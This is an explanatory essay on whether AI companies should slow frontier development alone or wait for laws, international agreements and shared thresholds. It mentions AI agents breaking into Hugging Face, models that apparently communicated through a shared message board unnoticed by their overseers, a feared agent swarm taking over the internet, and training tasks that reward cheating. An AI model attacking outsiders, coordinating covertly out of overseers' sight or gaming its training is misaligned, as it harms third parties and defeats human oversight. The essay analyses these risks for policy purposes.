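It doesn't prove that China rejects every limit. China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, and Clark said in October that China was not against regulation, according to AFP. But 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions have published a road map towards AI that improves its own successors. China could worry about the danger and still refuse terms that would keep it in second place.

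After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology, with a further exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel. It could help during an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in, but it commits neither country to slow down.

### Checking compliance across borders

In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improvement harder still, and a limit on the overall pace of development hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

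The comparison is only partly reassuring. Satellites could count many missile launchers. They can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a new model. To check that a company is observing a waiting period, inspectors would need its internal usage records, and neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's inspectors read those. Hot Air argues that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors.

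Testing of released models would be much easier to verify. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can test them. But this testing happens after release, and companies may never release the models that matter most for self-improvement. Countries could also count chips, though smuggling and hidden computing would make the count less reliable. A country that feared cheating would want to keep a large enough lead to withstand it, which leaves less room to slow down.

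### The earliest dates

The table gives separate dates for when a route first has an effect and when it could limit the pace of development. Its dates for future federal laws are estimates. Congress could pass a bill in spring 2027, but all three speakers on the panel that Keith covered doubted that a comprehensive law would come within a year. December 2027, when Congress will probably pass the defence act, is therefore a reasonable early date for a law. If an agency then took a year to choose measures, hire testers and license evaluators, it could start blocking models in December 2028.

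| Route | Earliest date | Whom it would bind, and to what | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | Every leading company that sells in the EU, including Chinese ones; testing, with no waiting period | The Commission's powers have begun |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Leading companies that offer models there; disclosure | Date set by law |
| White House accord | 31 January 2027 | The leading American companies, morally but not legally; internal controls and audits | Date agreed on 3 December |
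| Manchester Compact | 28 November 2027 | Governments, politically; companies only after national laws, in 2028 or later | Last day of the summit |
| Federal waiting period | Early 2028 | All American frontier companies | Passage in December 2027, then a few months' notice |
| Agreement between companies on capability limits | Early 2028 | Any company that signs | It probably needs an exemption from Congress |
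| Illinois audits | 2028 | Leading companies covered by the state's law; annual audits | Date set by law |
| Federal thresholds with power to block a model | December 2028 | All American frontier companies | Passage in December 2027, then a year of preparation |
| Speed limit shared with China | No date | Leading companies in both countries | No agreed text and no accepted way to check compliance |

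The federal dates assume that Trump signs the law or that enough Republicans help to override his veto. Otherwise, Congress would have to wait for the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029. If passing a law then took six months and preparation again took a year, an agency could first block a model in mid-2030. A disaster could persuade Congress to act much sooner, but building an agency able to judge the models would still take time.

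## Can a company wait for industry-wide tools before it acts?

A company that waits for an American law to slow everyone down will probably wait until 2028 or later, and it will release several more models in the meantime. The companies' leaders have given good reasons for acting only when their rivals do, but some of them also expect serious danger well before 2028.

### Why waiting can be reasonable

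Anthropic made the fullest case for companies acting together in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. It thought a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but feared it could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic wrote that this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without starting the wider public discussion Anthropic thinks is missing.

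Anthropic wrote that for a pause to be credible, the participants would have to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is hard, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. If companies had a way to check, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause as long as other leading developers verifiably did the same.

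In their November essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman write that companies make safety decisions without knowing what standards their rivals will apply. A company that adds four weeks of testing can't tell whether it is catching up with its rivals' precautions or letting them get ahead. Pachocki argued in September that AI companies can't deal with the risks alone and need common standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes further.

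OpenAI also has a reason to avoid long delays before release. It argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it can't predict every problem from theory and has to learn from models in real use. This is a good reason to release models in small steps when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, but a poor reason to hurry a model that could do great damage in its first week. It also doesn't apply to training and testing inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

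How much one careful company achieves depends on what its rivals do next. To see how sensitive the result is, suppose five companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. These numbers are invented.

| What the companies do | Chance of at least one serious accident that year |
|---|---|
| All five carry on as before | 18.5% |
| One halves its risk and the others don't change | 16.8% |
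| One leaves the race and the others don't change | 15.1% |
| One halves its risk, and the risk at each of the others rises to 4.5% | 18.5% |
| All five halve their risk | 9.6% |

A company that acts alone does some good, but only about a fifth as much as all five acting together. If its rivals respond by speeding up even slightly, the benefit disappears. People who favour waiting expect a result something like the one in the fourth row. Nobody has measured how much rivals speed up when a competitor slows down, and they could equally relax a little because they have less to fear.

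### The weak points in the case for waiting

The main objection to waiting comes from Anthropic's own post, which says that countries needed decades to build the inspections and trust behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, then adds, "We don't have that long." If this is right, a company that does nothing until full verification exists will act too late. The post is a good argument for building the tools quickly and against expecting much from one company pausing alone, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else as it is.

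Anthropic hasn't behaved as if it had to wait for industry-wide tools. In September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He also wrote that the three steps of his plan, which begins with single companies and ends with global coordination, don't have to happen strictly in order.

A promise that depends on everyone else is also easy to make. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June position "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This criticism is unfair to the reasoning behind the position, since a pause that only some companies observed could backfire. But if every company will act only after the others do, none of them will ever act, even if they are all sincere.

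AI companies could partly solve the problem of not knowing their rivals' standards by publishing their own. OpenAI can't make Google publish how long it tests a model, but it can publish its own figures so that Google at least knows what OpenAI does. Each company that does this reduces the problem for the others.

Somebody also has to try out shared tools before they are finished, or lawmakers will have no experience to draw on. When Congress considers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, it will want to know how a company separates safety work from capabilities work, and Anthropic's 14-day trial could show this. METR's and Apollo's first months inside the companies should likewise show which records an evaluator needs.

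### Accidents don't depend on rivals

The case for acting alone is strongest for a company's own accidents. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Competition may help explain why nobody had looked, but OpenAI didn't need Google's consent, a common measure or an act of Congress to check whether its agents could talk to each other.

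Amodei similarly wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A company that does this gets most of the benefit itself, and would want to contain its agents even if it had no rivals.

The argument for acting alone is weaker for misuse, because attackers can switch to a rival's model. Acting alone then protects people only while the company is ahead, though defenders can use that time to fix their software.

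### Can one company's example change the others?

Amodei answers the criticism that one company changes little with the idea of a "Race to the Top". Besides the effect on recruits, he expects other companies to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and he expects its published risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry. He adds that he does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

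OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators is some evidence for this, but no company is known to have copied a delay.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set an example from the front, encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He believes the safety practices at the "top" are still far from good enough, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can also set an example from second place, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to lead. He also suspects that some recruits praise a particular safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters.

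A company that acts first could also warn the others. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines Anthropic stopping because it has run out of ways to make its next model safe, then working hard to persuade the world that OpenAI and everyone else have the same problem. Anthropic has relied on three arguments that a model is safe: it can't do great harm, it isn't inclined to, and monitoring would catch it if it tried. In the story, the company's researchers find that at least two of these arguments have failed at once. People would have reason to believe the warning because the company had given up so much to make it, especially if it published the evidence.

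This may answer Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would not start a wider discussion. The November delay was a much quieter signal, because Amodei called it a precaution, insisted that AI can be built safely, and kept selling the existing models. A company can raise this kind of alarm only once or twice before people stop paying attention, so it would need very strong evidence.

### What follows from the leaders' own dates

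Some leaders have named dates that make waiting hard to defend. The argument runs as follows:

1. There is a serious chance that AI could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months of September 2026.
2. No shared tool able to slow or stop a model will bind the leading American companies before early 2028.
3. A company can take some precautions alone that would make its own models less likely to do such damage.
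4. At least some of these precautions do more good than harm, even after counting what the company loses to less careful rivals.
5. So a company whose leader believes all this should take those precautions now.

The first premise comes from Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. He calls this a worry, but the argument needs only a serious chance of it happening, so it holds even if he is unsure. Clark's forecasts support a similar premise. His figures imply about a 30% chance that a model will have fully trained its successor before a federal waiting period could begin, and a more than 60% chance that this will have happened by the time an agency could block a model. In May, he told an audience in London that self-improving AI could come "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima.

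The argument is much weaker against leaders who predict later dates. Hassabis sees a 50% chance that AI will match all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and a federal agency could be operating a year or more before then. Zuckerberg has given no date. Both can prefer to wait for Congress without being inconsistent, though they still have to deal with accidents that could happen tomorrow.

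Most people who favour waiting would dispute the fourth premise. They can accept that danger is near and the law is slow, but argue that if one company delays, a worse one will take the lead. This is a reasonable objection to measures that would give up a company's lead, but not to a precaution that takes a few days, so the case for acting now is much stronger for brief precautions.

#### If the dates are five years too early

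Anthropic's June post describes how the leaders' dates could be wrong. Research judgement may not improve with more computing and data, or the industry may run short of chips or electricity. When the company tested its models' judgement on 127 occasions where a researcher's next step had already been strong, a separate Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result leaves more room for human judgement than the company's better-known one, which came from occasions where a researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic still considers a stall unlikely, because none of its measurements has levelled off.

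The table compares the dates for a dangerous swarm with the earliest dates for federal action, where early 2028 means January 2028 and mid-2030 means June 2030.

| Federal tool | If the danger comes in March to September 2027 | If it comes in March to September 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period, early 2028 | 4 to 10 months too late | 50 to 56 months to spare |
| Power to block a model, December 2028 | 15 to 21 months too late | 39 to 45 months to spare |
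| The same power under the next president, mid-2030 | 33 to 39 months too late | 21 to 27 months to spare |

If a company had five more years, it could reasonably put most of its effort into getting a good law passed. Even if Congress had to wait for a new president, the agency enforcing the law would have almost two years to learn its job. An agreement with China could still come too late if it took decades, as Cold War agreements did.

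The case for delays that reduce a company's lead also becomes weaker. A company that gave up six weeks every year for five years would lose 30 weeks, more than twice the 13-week lead in the earlier example. Amodei's argument against a slowdown in 2023 would also apply, because researchers might learn more from a pause in 2030 than from one in 2027 if dangerous models are five years further off.

A company's case for containing its models depends little on forecasts of further progress, because models have already broken into real companies. Today's systems can also find serious software flaws very quickly. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks.

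Doubt about which dates are right weakens the case for extra testing but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a week of testing was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 400 chance of preventing a disaster. If a leader sees only a 20% chance that a dangerous model is near, the test needs more than a 1 in 80 chance of preventing the disaster when the model really is dangerous. A good test could still meet that requirement.

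### Should the companies be setting the pace?

Some critics think the companies shouldn't be the ones choosing between these options. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he argues that Amodei puts his business ahead of his worries, noting that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf sees the September plan as a set of proposals that all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise whenever they get in its way.

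Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators, who lack the government backing that gives bank supervisors their influence. An evaluator at Anthropic may also sit next to people with the same skills who earn several times as much. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and predicts that an evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, would eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators were paid as much as the staff, the money would probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

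Karpf wrote before METR's terms became public. Those terms address some of his objections, but they don't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. Barring evaluators from working for the company for two years after an assessment would help, but it could make them harder to recruit.

Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself fits less well than it did. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Amodei now wants officials to be able to block models and Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic observes. Anthropic would have to change its behaviour under such a law, which counts against the idea that it asks only for rules it already follows. Karpf could still reply that Anthropic is helping to write those rules.

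He also points to tools that already exist. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. Amodei wants to keep such liability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he thinks a company that obeys every AI rule should still pay for damage caused by its carelessness. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful even without an agreement among rivals. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

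Karpf is arguing about who should have power over the industry in the long run. His argument gives a company little guidance for the months before a government takes that power. He presumably would not want Anthropic to contain its agents less carefully in the meantime, so his position is compatible with acting now. He mainly warns the public against accepting voluntary steps as a substitute for law.

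### Should they stop racing?

A more radical criticism is that a careful company is still racing to build superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control one, being slightly more careful than rivals does not solve the problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement to halt dangerous advances until development can continue safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and some kinds of research, but people would keep access to current, safe AI. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Critics who want such an agreement have the most reason to want shared tools. They also have less reason than others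 to be satisfied with six weeks.

It is less clear what such a critic should want a single company to do. In the five-company example, a company that leaves the race reduces the risk more than one that halves its own, provided nobody takes its place. But its researchers and customers would probably go elsewhere, and it could no longer show lawmakers what a frontier model can do. Amodei's "theory of change" depends on the benefit of being able to show them outweighing the harm from the extra speed his company adds to the race.

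Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. Only the first would no longer apply if everyone stopped. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to state whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. In June, Anthropic expected to join a temporary pause if others verifiably did. Amodei's November essay does not make clear whether he would support an indefinite one on the same condition. If he would, he and his more radical critics disagree mainly about what is achievable. Otherwise, their disagreement is about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

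### Is the remedy worse than the danger?

Zuckerberg has implied that the industry has no need to slow down together, although Meta itself delayed a Muse model. He seems to think each company can judge its own models and act alone. This argument is most convincing if progress is as slow as he has found it to be. It doesn't cover the case where one company judges badly and the damage spreads to everyone else.

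Other critics worry about regulation itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the weakest point in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. Le Pogam also expects companies with many lawyers to write the rules and then keep newcomers out.

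Both fears are reasonable. An agency that can stop a training run can also make mistakes, favour a politically friendly company or give in to pressure from a president. Amodei asks for clearly defined procedures, and courts could review the agency's decisions, but neither would remove the danger. Compliance costs would also weigh more heavily on small companies. A testing programme that cost $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a newcomer that earned $100 million.

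Amodei would limit the rules to companies building models at or near the frontier. Most of the rules would not apply to a small firm that uses other companies' models, but they would apply to a well-funded newcomer training its own. The agency could help newcomers by testing their models at public expense.

These objections concern compulsory rules, and none gives a company a reason to contain its agents badly or rush its tests. Someone who distrusts regulators should want companies to do more voluntarily, because another public accident would strengthen the case for the laws they fear.

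The harm a slowdown could do to patients and other people who could benefit from AI is harder to address. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while people kept using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that researchers have barely begun to use existing models. That reduces the harm, but it doesn't help someone whose disease only a stronger model could cure. Amodei accepts this harm for a delay of a year or two because he thinks the delay would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

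### What works alone, and what doesn't

The measures a company can take differ greatly in how much they depend on rivals, but people often argue about whether companies should "act" as if this were a single decision.

| Measure | What one company can achieve | What it gives up | Does it work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain tests and training | Its agents are less likely to attack outsiders | Some computing and staff time | Yes |
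| Give external evaluators longer access | Better evidence about its own models | A few days, if access starts early | Yes |
| Publish testing times | Outsiders can see whether testing shrinks | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Protect model weights | Its models are harder to steal | Staff time and convenience | Yes |
| Delay a release | Customers can't misuse the model in the meantime | Sales, and possibly customers | Yes, at a cost |
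| Delay pretraining | A safer start for its next model | Up to the whole length of the delay | Yes, at a cost |
| Wait before using a new model in research | Time to study the model | More time as models speed up research | Yes, at a cost |
| Observe a common capability threshold | Little, unless rivals stop there too | Possibly its whole lead | No |
| Slow the whole field | Almost nothing | Possibly its whole lead | No |

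Containment and repairs to the training process both take engineers, computing and attention, but they are useful regardless of what rivals do. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. If a training task rewards cheating, Anthropic benefits from fixing it even if Google does not fix similar problems.

Giving external evaluators longer access to a model can delay its launch less than one might expect. Suppose a company needs two weeks after finishing a model to prepare its product, complete its safeguards and write the system card. If evaluators get the finished model on the first day and need three weeks, the launch is delayed by only one week. They could shorten that delay by preparing their tests on earlier versions. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, so a company could give an evaluator several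 times as long before the delay became a serious competitive problem.

Publishing testing times is the easiest measure. A system card could list when each evaluator received each version of the model, when access ended, whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, and which tests were unfinished at launch. The company already has this information. The dates would be of little help to rivals after a launch, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Companies more likely omit them because short testing periods look bad.

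Delay sets a company back, but the company can limit how much. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its six-week pretraining delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If that work preserved a third of the progress Anthropic would otherwise have made, the delay would set it back four weeks.

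Whether a four-week delay is too short depends on its purpose. Anthropic can use the time to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned, even if no rival slows down. But Lifland's group expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The delay could therefore be a good way to make one model safer even if it barely slows the field. Supporters and critics often judge it by different standards.

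A company acting alone can use safety thresholds to protect its own model, but it can't stop a rival from building a more capable one. 80,000 Hours compares thresholds to a rule that builders must prove a skyscraper safe before adding more floors, so that a delay lasts only as long as the repair. Safety frameworks already contain such checkpoints, but each company sets its own and can change them later. A checkpoint also usually takes effect only once a dangerous model exists, and thieves could steal that model while the company is proving it safe.

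### Where the sides disagree

None of the leaders or critics discussed here argues that a company should leave its agents poorly contained until its rivals improve. A company that neglects containment can't defend itself with Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, because that argument is about losing a lead, and containing agents barely reduces a company's lead.

The dispute over delays is largely about facts. Someone who thinks rivals will speed up when one company slows down, or that the next company in line is much more careless, should oppose most delays by a single company. A few such delays should make sense to someone who expects rivals to carry on as before, especially if the delay fixes a known fault. Timing matters too, because giving up a lead is worthwhile only if the danger is close enough for the extra time to be useful.

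The dispute over common thresholds is mostly about who should set and enforce them. Altman and Brockman want companies to start agreeing on standards, while Amodei believes only a law will make everyone comply. Karpf doesn't want the industry to shape that law, and Le Pogam fears whoever enforces it. Better tests would not settle this, because people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about who should be allowed to stop it.

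A company that favours shared limits could propose specific ones now. OpenAI could name a score at which it would stop training until its monitoring met a stated standard. The offer would apply only if Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI accepted the same limit by a certain date. OpenAI would not fall behind if they refused, and the public would learn which companies had refused. Anthropic could add similar details to its June statement, which gave no date or capability limit. An American court might treat such an offer as an invitation to restrain competition, so the companies would probably need to propose it to the government as a rule, including the score and the date.
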